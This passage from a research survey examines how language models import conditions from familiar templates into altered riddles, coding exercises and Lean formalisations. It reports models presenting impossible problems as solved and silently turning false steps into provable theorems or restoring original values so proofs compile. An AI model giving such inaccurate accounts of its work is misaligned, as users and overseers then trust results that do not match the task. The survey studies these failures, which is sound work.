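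Fascendini and colleagues had the same problem. They had planned to accept one answer per question, but some of the alternatives turned out to be logically valid. For example, if the cowboy leaves on Monday, the horse can still be called Sunday. They therefore reported a lenient score that accepts such answers, which is the 50.7% figure. All nine models also did worse on the plain questions under the stricter rule. Ambiguity can explain some of the errors in these studies, but it is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap that remains under lenient scoring.

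The possibility of a typing error is harder to dismiss. Someone who asks how a cowboy can arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday has probably misremembered the riddle, and might be grateful for the answer about the horse. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick could be rational if nearly all such questions in the training data have one, but reply that the models still fail to check whether this question needs one. That describes the behaviour fairly, but it doesn't show that expecting a trick is a mistake in everyday conversation.

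Jang and colleagues tested the idea by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. They tried three versions of this hint. The best one raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on those from MATH500. So the model probably did suspect errors in some cases, but most of its wrong answers survived the assurance. (Some of those will be due to the faulty answer keys, which no hint can fix.)

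The patient descriptions in *MedEinst* largely avoid the objection that the writer may have misquoted a famous text, because they are not based on one. Four physicians judged 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs to be valid. However, the familiar pattern here is a typical case of a disease, which is less like a named problem than a riddle or a puzzle is.

Even when a reader has good reason to suspect an error, silently solving a different problem is a poor response. A careful person would answer the question as written and mention the famous version, or ask which one was meant. Stating the assumption matters more for a program than for a riddle, since the user may run the program on many inputs without seeing what it assumes. Models don't always mention a suspected error. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem (2026)* reports that a model may identify a problem as having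 no solution and still present it as solved.

### Replacing a condition and adding one

The altered puzzles in these experiments usually state a condition that the familiar version contradicts. Most of the experiments therefore measure something slightly different from an imported condition. In the travelling purchaser problem, the template adds a requirement to visit every market, which the specification doesn't address.

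When a model replaces a stated condition with the familiar one, the set of feasible solutions can grow or shrink. One of the altered AIME problems states that z is a positive real number, but the models treated z as a complex number, as in the original. This is under-constraint, because it admits values that the text forbids. In the garage puzzle from ReasoningTrap, a car arrives at a garage with infinitely many spaces, only some of which are taken, so the attendant can send it to any free space. In the well-known hotel version, every room is taken and all the guests have to move. A solver who assumed that the garage was full would rule out the easy solution, which is over-constraint.

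A model that ignores a written condition seems likely to add an unwritten one even more readily, since nothing in the text contradicts it. But the first behavior doesn't imply the second. The model might follow the familiar version because it suspects that a strange written condition is an error, and that reason doesn't apply when the specification doesn't mention the condition at all.

A few results come closer to the case where a problem leaves a condition unstated and the model supplies one. Jang and colleagues describe reasoning models that were given a simplified card-guessing problem and assumed a two-card setup from a more complicated one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the faulty steps in 50 chains of reasoning from small open models. It classified between 21% and 23% of the faulty premises as assumptions that the puzzle did not support. However, GPT-4o agreed with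 human annotators only 71% of the time, and the category does not distinguish remembered assumptions from invented ones.

The most suitable test would delete a rule from a famous puzzle and check whether the model puts it back. Jang and colleagues made some of their puzzles this way, but they report one score for all 80, which combines these puzzles with those whose premises changed.

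## Standard solutions to non-standard programming tasks

In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) ran a version of this deletion test on ordinary programming exercises, where no solver is involved and the template is a known algorithm or a coding habit. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, 115 Python exercises from the practice site HackerRank. Codex solved 111 of them without seeing any examples.

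They then removed the description of the input and output format from 100 exercises. A program can read two numbers from one line or from two, so Codex had to choose a format. In 84 cases its program still passed HackerRank's tests, which expect the original format. Some formats are easy to guess, but in many cases Codex had probably reproduced the format from memory. This counted as a success because the tests contained the same unstated condition.

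When Karmakar and D'Ambros kept only the first sentence of each of 88 exercises, Codex still wrote the full original solution for 33 of them. One prompt mentioned only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program to calculate the average mark, as the deleted text required.

Karmakar and D'Ambros changed the goals of 20 programming exercises, and Codex failed 17 of the altered versions. When asked for the product of the numbers in a set, for example, it returned code for their sum. They report that Codex often solved the original exercise in these cases but don't say how often, so the changed goal explains at most 17 failures.

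A follow-up suggests the true number may be well below such a limit. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) reversed three beginners' tasks, for instance by asking for descending instead of ascending order, and read 20 Codex programs for each. The average share of correct programs fell from 49% to 25%, but they describe only five of the 60 programs as solving the original task. Many of the others took the right approach but made small mistakes, such as printing unnecessary text. A drop in accuracy on altered tasks is therefore a poor measure of template retrieval.

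### Two medians become one

A well-known exercise on LeetCode, another practice site, gives two sorted arrays (lists of numbers) and asks for the median of all the numbers together. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, wrote a prompt that looks similar but asks a different question: "return the medians of the two arrays". It does not say that the arrays are sorted. Python's standard library can do the job in one line:

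```
return statistics.median(nums1), statistics.median(nums2)
```

Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini all returned code for the LeetCode exercise instead. They added two conditions from that exercise. The first, that each array is already sorted, fills a gap, since the prompt doesn't specify the order. The second, that the answer is a single number, contradicts the prompt's plural "medians".

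Suppose the arrays are [3, 1, 2] and [10]. The correct answers are 2 and 10, the median of each array. A common solution to the LeetCode exercise merges the arrays by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers, which works only if both arrays are sorted. Here it produces 3, 1, 2, 10 and averages the middle two numbers, giving 1.5. The faster solution, which uses binary search, also returns 1.5. Sorting the arrays first would fix the ordering error, but the program would still combine the arrays and return 2.5, the median of all four numbers.

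This is a clear example of imported conditions in ordinary code, but it is a single prompt given to models that are now old. The prompt also makes the mistake more likely because it looks like a damaged copy of the LeetCode original. It keeps the original's variable names and input limits, and its sentence about running time breaks off before giving a figure. The limits also allow an empty array, which has no median of its own.

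The same five models solved another task by Sendyka and colleagues despite its resemblance to the median exercise. In this task, an array consists of two sorted arrays joined end to end, and the program must find which of the two is longer. The limits and required running time are the same as in the median exercise. When the researchers garbled the text, none of the models solved the task, and three of the five treated it as the median exercise.

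Their main experiment shows how little text a model needs to recognise a familiar exercise. They took 20 old LeetCode tasks and 20 published in March 2025, after all five models had been released, and damaged them by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end. In 900 attempts at the most heavily damaged versions of each set, the models succeeded 122 times on the old tasks and never on the new ones. From the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ" alone, all five models wrote a program that reverses the digits of a number.

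### Coding habits that survive a prohibition

A template can also be a habit, such as using a particular library or styling web pages in a certain way. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested whether models would give up such habits when told to. Each of the twelve programming tasks had six requirements, two of which went against what Tang expected a model to do by default, for example by banning a popular tool.

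Over 247 runs, the models failed 0.2% of the ordinary requirements and 9.5% of those that went against habit. Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to *default bias*, where the code followed a recognisable standard pattern despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and full sentences worked no better than terse tags.

All 36 of these failures came from two web-page tasks that required CSS Modules, a system that keeps styling in a separate file. The models usually wrote the styling directly into the page's code, and failed the requirement in 17 of 21 runs of one task and 19 of 21 of the other. Without these two requirements, the group's failure rate is about 2%.

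Tang also warns that some requirements conflicted. One of the two web-page tasks asked for a single output file and for CSS Modules, which normally need a separate styling file. Tang treats five failures as contested for this reason and notes that excluding them would reduce the total from 47 to 42 without changing the conclusions. This correction is probably too small, because the conflicting instructions appeared in all 21 runs of the task and could also explain the 17 failures that Tang attributes to habit.

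A second experiment did not involve styling. It tested Claude Opus on eight other prohibitions, with nine runs for each, and the model obeyed seven of them every time. It broke the eighth, a ban on `urllib`, Python's standard toolkit for web addresses, in all nine runs. It handled the network connection by other means, as instructed, but still used `urllib` to split an address into its parts. It may have done this out of habit, or it may have taken the ban to cover only the connection. Tang suggests that a ban on a whole toolkit is easier to break than a ban on one specific use.

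These results are related to imported conditions but are not direct evidence of them. They show that a default can persist despite an explicit instruction, but only a few defaults did, and no named problem was involved.

### Problems that standard templates solve

Standard methods also explain much of why models program well. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from programming contests. Medallists from international olympiads labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it requires. Models did well on "knowledge-heavy" problems, which a contestant can often solve by combining ready-made pieces of code. They also did well on problems whose solutions follow a familiar pattern of reasoning, such as *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones.

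Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory, greedy and constructive problems, which depend on noticing something new. These were far below their ratings on the other two kinds of problem. Edge cases were another common weakness. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in its implementation. We would expect this from a programmer who knows many methods well and sometimes picks the wrong one. But a faulty original idea would also count as an error in logic, so the comparison can't show how often a template caused the failure.

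At least the strongest systems no longer have this weakness on unfamiliar contest problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the finals of AtCoder, a contest whose problems require a lot of thought and relatively little code (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). The five included two that none of the 12 human finalists solved (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A specialised system described in Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27.

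These victories show that models no longer need a ready-made template, but not that they ignore a misleading one. Testing this requires a problem that resembles a familiar one but needs a different solution.

### Altered contest problems in 2026

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) builds non-standard problems by altering existing ones from contest and practice sites, and accepts a new version only if the original solution fails on it. In one example, the original task is to add up stretches of a fixed list of numbers. The usual method stores running totals, so that each sum takes one subtraction. In the new version, the numbers can change between questions and the program must report the largest number in a stretch, so running totals no longer work.

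Two fairly recent models solved far fewer of the altered problems than of the originals. GPT-5.4 fell from 92.3% to 55.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. The table also shows results for prompts that included the most similar original problem. The last column gives the share of all answers that were wrong and reused the old algorithm.

| Model | Prompt | Altered problems solved | Wrong answers that reused the old algorithm | Reuse as a share of all answers |
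|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Problem only | 55.8% | 19.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | With similar original | 70.7% | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Problem only | 56.5% | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | With similar original | 72.1% | 17.7% | 4.9% |

By this measure, most of the wrong answers did not reuse the old algorithm. Song and colleagues warn that showing a model the original problem can anchor it to the original solution, since reuse then makes up a larger share of the errors. But these two models also made far fewer errors when shown the original problem, and reuse became slightly rarer overall. The warning fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better, because its reuse rose from about 2% to 11% of all answers.

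The figures are rough. The two newer models attempted 52 problems each, and the detailed results for the older models rest on only 11. The measure of reuse may also be too low. It attributes 19.7% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to reuse of the old solution, but when the researchers classified 400 of the model's failures by hand, they attributed 42.3% to it. Many of the altered problems are also harder, because they have much larger inputs and need a faster method.

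The older failures have not entirely gone. In a minority of cases, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered a new problem with the program for an old one. Neither is among the strongest models at the end of 2026, and there seem to be no comparable results for the newest ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-medians prompt or the altered HackerRank exercises with a current model either.

### Tests that expose an imported precondition

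A *precondition* is a property that the input must have for a program to work correctly. An imported condition removes permitted solutions in a model-written combinatorial solver, but in ordinary code it often acts as an extra precondition, reducing the range of inputs the program handles correctly. Tests drawn from the standard problem stay within that smaller range. Every test for the LeetCode exercise uses sorted arrays and expects one number, so a program that imports both conditions would pass them all.

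A useful test must break the precondition in a way that changes the answer. The table gives four examples. In the second, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The fourth concerns Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the cheapest route. Its textbook form never revises the cost of reaching a place once that cost is settled.

| Standard method | Precondition | Test that misses the error | Test that exposes it |
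|---|---|---|---|
| Take the middle entry as the median | The array is in order | [1, 2, 3] or [3, 2, 1] gives 2, which is correct | [3, 1, 2] gives 1 instead of 2 |
| Pack the items with the most value per unit of weight first | Items can be divided | A weight limit of 11 gives 16, which is correct | A limit of 10 gives 9 instead of 14 |
| Store running totals | The numbers never change | The sum of 4, 5 and 6 is 15, which is correct | Add 1 to the first number and ask again: 15 instead of 16 |
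| Dijkstra's algorithm | No leg has a negative cost | A to B costs 2, A to C 3, C to B 2: the cheapest way to B costs 2, which is correct | Change the last cost to −2: 2 instead of 1 |

The first row shows that testing an unsorted input does not always expose the error. Reversing a sorted array leaves its middle entry in place, so a tester who tried only [3, 2, 1] would wrongly conclude that the program can handle any order.

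The second row resembles a case from *AlgoBench*. In a knapsack problem with indivisible items, the sampled programs packed by value per unit of weight, and all of them passed the tests. Only a separate check on the type of algorithm revealed the mistake. Even people looking for the error can easily write tests that miss it. When Song and colleagues skipped the step that runs the original solution on each altered problem, the original solution passed 38.7% of the altered problems, compared with 3.2% when they included that step.

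The expected answers need the same care as the inputs. Karmakar and D'Ambros propose generating many variants of an exercise and comparing each program's output with that of a correct reference program. If a language model writes the reference, it may import the same precondition, and the wrong program will pass the test. In *AlgoSkill* (2026), for example, one model wrote the altered problems, the reference solutions and the test inputs, and the expected answers came from running those solutions. *AlgoBench* guards against this by comparing each new reference solution with a slow program that tries every possibility, on at least 1,000 small random inputs. The slow program needs no clever method, so it has fewer preconditions to import, but it will still be wrong if whoever wrote it misread the altered problem.

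## Extra hypotheses in formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, an extra hypothesis reduces the range of cases a theorem covers, much as an imported precondition does for a program. The theorem can still have a correct proof, which a proof checker such as Lean will accept.

### A valid proof of a weaker theorem

A theorem in Lean lists its hypotheses before a colon and its conclusion after it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, use the example that if a > b and b > c, then a > c. One way to write it is:

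```
theorem transitivity (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c) : a > c := by
  sorry
```

The first bracket declares a, b and c to be real numbers, and the next two contain the hypotheses. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean's *kernel*, the program that checks each step of a proof, accepts the proof only if the conclusion follows from everything before the colon. A variable's type therefore also acts as a hypothesis. For example, declaring x to be a natural number instead of a real number restricts the theorem to whole numbers from 0 upwards.

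Suppose a text claims that H implies C, but the formal version adds a hypothesis E and so claims only that H and E together imply C. The formal version follows from the original claim, since whatever follows from H alone also follows from H and E, but the reverse does not hold. To recover the original theorem from the weaker one, someone would have to prove that H implies E, in which case E was unnecessary.

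If E contradicts H, no case satisfies both, so the theorem is true and can be proved in Lean whatever C is. The worst version of the mistake therefore looks like a success in Lean, whereas a solver returns INFEASIBLE when an over-constrained model has no solutions.

Rings give a simple example. A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the whole numbers (including negative ones) or the two-by-two matrices. In a *commutative* ring, ab always equals ba, which is not true of matrices. A standard theorem states that in any ring, if 1 − ab has an inverse, so does 1 − ba. The proof takes some ingenuity: if u is the inverse of 1 − ab, then 1 + bua is the inverse of 1 − ba. Here is a version for commutative rings only:

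```
theorem swap {R : Type*} [CommRing R] (a b : R)
    (h : IsUnit (1 - a * b)) : IsUnit (1 - b * a) := by
  rw [mul_comm b a]
  exact h
```

The proof swaps b and a and then repeats the hypothesis. It is valid, but the theorem is trivial because ab and ba are always equal in a commutative ring. If we replace `CommRing` with `Ring`, the first step fails.

A language model might write `CommRing` here for at least three reasons. Many textbooks work mainly with commutative rings, so the model may have recalled the hypothesis along with the rest of a familiar formulation. It may have added the hypothesis to get a statement that compiles or that Lean can prove. Or it may have misread "any ring". Only the first is template retrieval, but the theorem looks the same in all three cases.

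### When the extra hypothesis is not the fault

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) compared model-written Lean statements with reference answers for 186 textbook exercises. In one exercise on commutative rings, the model's statement repeatedly failed to match the reference because the reference was wrong. The reference was an "if and only if" statement whose left side was "p divides 0". That is true of every p, because p times 0 is 0, so the left side placed no condition on p. This holds in every ring, commutative or not, so the case is not an example of an imported condition.

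The other persistent disagreement also came from an error in the reference. The exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n is not a whole number, but the reference added the same fraction n times. The language model formalised the sum correctly.

Some hypotheses belong in a formal theorem even though the original text does not state them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) discusses the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The paper's correct Lean version requires the set to be non-empty, which the sentence does not mention. The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so a word-for-word translation would be false. A mathematician would expect any competent reader to supply the missing condition. A reviewer who rejected every hypothesis that the text does not explicitly support would reject the correct theorem.

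Mohammad and Sheikh also give a version that is provable but nearly meaningless. It swaps the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y", so it states only that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large. Choosing x = y proves it. This version adds no extra hypothesis, but Lean accepts it as readily as the correct theorem.

### Edited proofs and the reverted rate

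Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested whether language models translate the proof they are given or write the expected one instead. They took 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition and coursework problems, and 500 from MATH-500. They made 2,637 edits, each a single small change to a problem's statement or proof. An edit changed a number, reversed a symbol such as ≤, or deleted the reasoning for a step while keeping its result.

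For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the edit might change 14 to 16. The new step is wrong, but a translator should still carry it over so that Lean can expose the error. Gui and colleagues sorted the outputs into three groups:

- **Faithful:** the Lean code contains the edited value, here 16.
- **Reverted:** the code contains the original value, 14.
- **Unclear:** the code contains neither.

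The *faithful rate* is the share of faithful outputs among those that are either faithful or reverted, and the *reverted rate* is the rest. Both rates exclude unclear outputs, which are often the majority. The table gives results for number edits on miniF2F. Its last three columns count all outputs for edits to the proof, including unclear ones.

| Model | Faithful rate, statement edits | Faithful rate, proof edits | Followed the edit | Restored the original | Neither |
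|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9% | 7.3% | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0% | 5.3% | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3% | 8.3% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9% | 10.1% | 5% | 48% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 4.1% | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| ProofBridge | 78.6% | 39.4% | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| ProofFlow | 52.8% | 32.6% | 26% | 54% | 20% |

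When given edited proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 29% of its outputs and followed the edit in only 3 of 241. Most outputs contained neither number, typically because an automated Lean command closed the proof without writing out the step, or because the proof took another route. The reverted rate excludes these outputs, which is why it is 95.9% for Gemini. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for translating proofs, followed the edit more often than Gemini did, but they too restored the original more often than they kept the edit.

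Careless misreading does not explain these reversions well, because it would not produce the original number so consistently. It is harder to tell whether the model remembered the original problem or corrected the error so that its code would compile. The prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, and a proof that passes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 cannot compile unless the model leaves the step unproved. The model therefore had a good reason to restore 14, and it could work out 14 from the previous line without remembering the problem. In another case, an edited proof included an instruction to rewrite 4 as 5². ProofBridge wrote 2² instead, a correction that also requires only arithmetic.

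Editing the statement offers a better chance of detecting recall. Most of the models usually followed these edits, but Gemini restored the original in 77% of the identifiable cases on miniF2F and 86% on MATH-500. Gui and colleagues consider this consistent with a strong tendency to recall or re-derive the original problem. Recall is plausible because both collections are public and widely used, but the prompt also contained the unedited proof, which would often have revealed the original number.

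The results for deleted proof steps are weaker evidence. On miniF2F, the models supplied the missing reasoning in 57% to 86% of identifiable cases, but even a one-word Lean command counted as supplying it. Filling the gap is also reasonable when the goal is a working proof, though not when the task is to check a student's argument. The smallest Kimina model appeared the most faithful on this test, but it had left the proof empty in about two thirds of the outputs counted as faithful.

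Gui and colleagues also tested whether wording alone affects the result by rewording whole problems and proofs without changing the mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover's share of fully correct formalisations on miniF2F rose from 1.2% to 12.7% with one rewording. But for the three models they sampled repeatedly, chance accounted for most of the variation. Two ProofBridge outputs for the same miniF2F text disagreed on correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for two outputs for different wordings.

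### False steps that become provable theorems

Cornish and colleagues looked for unfaithful translations without using reference answers. They collected 12,784 correct reasoning steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 make a false version of each. Eight language models translated both versions into Lean statements, and a separate prover tried to prove each statement or its negation. If the translation of a false step is provable in Lean, the translation must have changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call *silent correction*.

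The method depends on the altered steps being false. Three language models judged an average of 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human annotators largely agreed. When the prover fails to settle a statement, that statement does not count as a silent correction, so the true rate of silent corrections may be higher than the measured rate.

The table shows five ways a false step became provable. The second and fourth examples come from an additional set of alterations that a simple rule-based program made.

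| Correct step | Altered step | What the Lean statement did | Formaliser | Why Lean can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 108 | 2 × 54 = 118 | Concluded 108 | StepFun | The arithmetic is correct again |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45 | 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Made x a natural number | Kimina | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 4)) | 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) on the right | Made n a natural number | Qwen Plus | Division of natural numbers rounds both sides down to 0 |
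| 1000 / 2 = 500 | 1000 − 2 = 686 | Added contradictory rates and totals | Kimina | Anything follows from a contradiction |
| Change = amount paid − total cost | Change = amount paid + total cost | Added the altered equation as a hypothesis | Claude Opus 4.7 | The conclusion repeats the hypothesis |

All but the first involve an extra condition, though the causes probably differ. Kimina correctly typed x as a real number when the step was correct, and used a narrower type only when the step was false. If the type had come from a template for this problem, it should have been the same both times. The difference suggests that Kimina was biased towards provable statements, although a single pair of outputs could also differ by chance.

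The third example looks more like the effect of a notational convention. Mathematicians commonly use n for a whole number, so Qwen may have defaulted to a natural number. Cornish and colleagues do not report which type Qwen used for the correct version, and that information would help settle the question.

The test counts the last example as a silent correction, but it may not be an error. Without a hypothesis that defines *change*, even the correct equation is false as a theorem, because it would have to hold for any three real numbers. Claude therefore needed such a hypothesis for either version, and it copied the altered plus sign accurately. The step was closer to a definition than to a provable claim.

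All four specialised formalisers silently corrected many false steps. Goedel was the best at keeping correct steps correct, but it also corrected the most errors on the three hardest of the four problem collections. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training on correct Lean proofs. When they used the rule-based alterations instead, the share of Goedel's statements that Lean could prove rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on those collections. They think Goedel could detect these cruder errors more easily. Some of the rise may also have occurred because the rules occasionally produced a true statement, for example by turning "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

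The general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) silently corrected far fewer steps. However, their prompt included an instruction not to correct mistakes and an example that copied a wrong sum exactly. Cornish and colleagues describe this prompt only for the general-purpose models, so the instruction may explain part of the difference.

Gemini's results in the two studies suggest that the instructions matter a good deal. When Gui and colleagues asked it for a complete proof that compiles, it usually restored the original text. When Cornish and colleagues asked only for a statement and told it to keep mistakes, it preserved more errors than the other three general-purpose models. The studies used different problems, so the comparison is not controlled. But if recall alone explained the restorations, changing the instructions should have made less difference.

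A missing hypothesis is easier to catch than an extra one. In one problem, a, b and c were the roots of a particular equation, but the formaliser Herald left that out and required only that abc = 1. The resulting statement was that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 for all such numbers. The prover refuted it with 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1. Adding a hypothesis to a true theorem leaves it true, so there is no counterexample to reveal the addition.

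### Pressure to compile

A statement can express the right mathematics and still fail to compile, for instance because it uses a name that Lean does not recognise. Many systems send the error messages back to the language model and ask for another attempt. In principle, the model could then get the statement to compile by changing its meaning.

Dai and colleagues measured this with DeepSeek V4-Pro on their 186 exercises. One run allowed a single attempt, and another allowed up to three retries with Lean's error messages. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each statement meant the same as the reference answer.

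| Run | Compiles, right meaning | Compiles, wrong meaning | Right meaning, does not compile | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| With error messages | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |

The most relevant group is the 61 statements that had the right meaning but did not compile. In the second run, 23 of the corresponding exercises had a statement that compiled with the right meaning, and only one had a statement that compiled with the wrong meaning. This suggests that pressure to compile rarely makes a correct statement wrong.

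Fourteen of the 16 exercises with a wrong meaning came out right in the second run, while eight others newly went wrong. The error messages can't explain all 14 improvements, because Lean had raised no error on the original statements. A different first attempt or an inconsistent verdict from Claude seems more likely. Of the eight that newly went wrong, four had already been wrong in meaning and three had been correct and compiled the first time, so retries are not an obvious cause of those either.

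These statements ended in `sorry`, so they only had to be well formed. The models that Gui and colleagues tested also had to supply a proof, which Lean accepts only if the theorem is provable. Having to prove the theorem gives a model a much stronger incentive to change a false claim, and the good result for compiling does not extend to this case.

Dai and colleagues also mention a formal statement that uses the integers modulo 2 where the text refers to any two-element field. This makes little mathematical difference, because all two-element fields have the same structure. But Lean treats them as different objects, so a user would need an extra argument to apply the theorem to another one.

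### How common are unfaithful statements?

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of the statements one system produced in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the text. Their examples of faulty hypotheses are cases where a hypothesis was omitted. The figure also covers every other kind of difference, including reordered quantifiers and wrong types, so it does not estimate how often models add hypotheses.

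Two inconsistencies in the paper are also reasons to treat the figure as rough. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the pilot once as a random sample of 400 outputs and once as a study of graduate-level analysis. They report that their benchmark contains 2,183 pairs of statements, but the categories in their breakdown add up to 2,132.

One of Mohammad and Sheikh's case studies is also mathematically wrong. It uses the theorem that a map between groups is injective (it never sends two elements to the same place) if it respects the group operation and sends only the identity to the identity. A language model stated this for *monoids*, which are like groups but need not have inverses, and that version is false. For example, consider the non-negative whole numbers under addition, and the set {0, 1} under "take the larger". The map from the first to the second that sends 0 to 0 and every positive number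 to 1 meets both conditions, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change from groups to monoids as a harmless convention, and their detection method did not detect the missing hypothesis either.

Dai and colleagues found an error rate of a similar order of magnitude for undergraduate exercises. In the single-attempt run, 16 of the 111 statements that compiled (about 14%) had the wrong meaning. With error messages, 10 of 141 (7%) did, and two of those ten were the faulty reference answers. Neither study counted added hypotheses separately.

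Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a suitable category in *FormalRx*. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who audited the solvers.) After reviewing about 2,000 mismatched pairs of texts and formal statements, they divided the errors into 28 classes. One of these, *redundant premise*, covers conditions that the text does not contain.

Even this class would miss many imported conditions, because an error that also fits a more specific class is counted there instead. An unnecessary requirement that n be positive is classified as a positivity constraint error, together with missing or incorrect positivity requirements. Replacing an arbitrary ring with a commutative ring would probably count as an error in the type of object. Counting every added condition would require checking several classes and separating additions from omissions.

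The published class sizes don't show how often each error occurs in practice. Redundant premises make up 4.4% of the 52,521 examples and missing premises 13.8%, but Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 insert nearly all of these errors into correct statements. The percentages therefore depend more on which errors Claude could insert, and which of the results still compiled and passed a second check, than on which errors formalisers make.

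They trained a model on these examples to detect and classify errors. On their own test set, it scored 0.88 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure of detection accuracy, when deciding whether a statement matched its text. On a collection of naturally occurring errors, it scored 0.60, behind GPT-5-mini at 0.74. Its explanations still helped a formaliser repair statements. With them as feedback on 100 problems, the number of problems with at least one correct statement rose from 42 to 49, compared with 44 when the feedback only marked statements as wrong.

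Benchmarks also contain such errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues left miniF2F and ProofNet out of their training data because earlier reviews had found many formal statements in them that did not match their texts. These errors affect Gui and colleagues' experiment on miniF2F less, because they compared each output with the edited text rather than with a reference formalisation.

Outside mathematics, the language models that translated legal texts in *Know Your Limits* added unsupported assumptions as axioms. Such an axiom can do more damage than an extra hypothesis in one theorem. A careful reader can see the hypothesis in the theorem itself, but any later conclusion can rely on the axiom without stating it.

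### Separating recall from the other causes

None of these experiments isolates recall of a familiar theorem. Gui and colleagues largely rule out random misreading, but in their tests a model that remembers the original theorem and a model that repairs an error usually write the same thing. Cornish and colleagues show that whether a step is true affects how it is translated, which is evidence of pressure towards provable statements. Dai and colleagues track what happens when a statement has to compile. *FormalRx* and *The Faithfulness Gap* classify errors by what is wrong with the statement, regardless of the cause.

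To test recall, researchers would need texts that are already correct and complete. The theorem about 1 − ab is suitable because it is true in every ring. When a formaliser only has to write the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, adding commutativity doesn't help. If it wrote `CommRing` anyway, the need for a statement that compiles or can be proved would be an unlikely explanation.

The model might still misread the theorem, so the researchers could first ask it to list the hypotheses in words. They could also restate the theorem with invented names for the ring and its operations, much as Malek and colleagues retold their altered puzzles. If the model listed the hypotheses correctly but then added commutativity only in the familiar wording, that would be much better evidence of an imported condition than any of the examples above.

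## How imported conditions differ from reasoning mistakes

An imported condition differs from a reasoning mistake in how it arises, even when both produce exactly the same line of Lean. A formaliser might add commutativity because it recalls the condition from a textbook or because it misreads "any ring". Basic probability makes this difference precise enough to derive signs of an imported condition, although researchers have tested only some of them.

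### A simple model of the error

Let x be the text of a problem, T a template that might fit it, and c a condition such as "visit every market". The probability that c belongs to the problem is

P(c | x) = the sum over all T of P(T | x) · P(c | T, x).

The bar means "given". P(T | x) is how likely the template is, given the text, and P(c | T, x) is how likely the condition is, given both the template and the text. The sum runs over every template that might apply, including "none of the known ones". The formula is a standard identity that holds for any consistent reader, so we can't learn anything about language models from it alone. The hypothesis is that a model that imports a condition uses P(c | T), how often the condition goes with the template in general, when it should use P(c | T, x).

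Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a shopping request has an 80% chance of being a travelling salesman problem. Of problems with that template, 95% require a visit to every location, and of other errands, 10% do. A model that ignores what the text says about skipping markets arrives at

0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.78.

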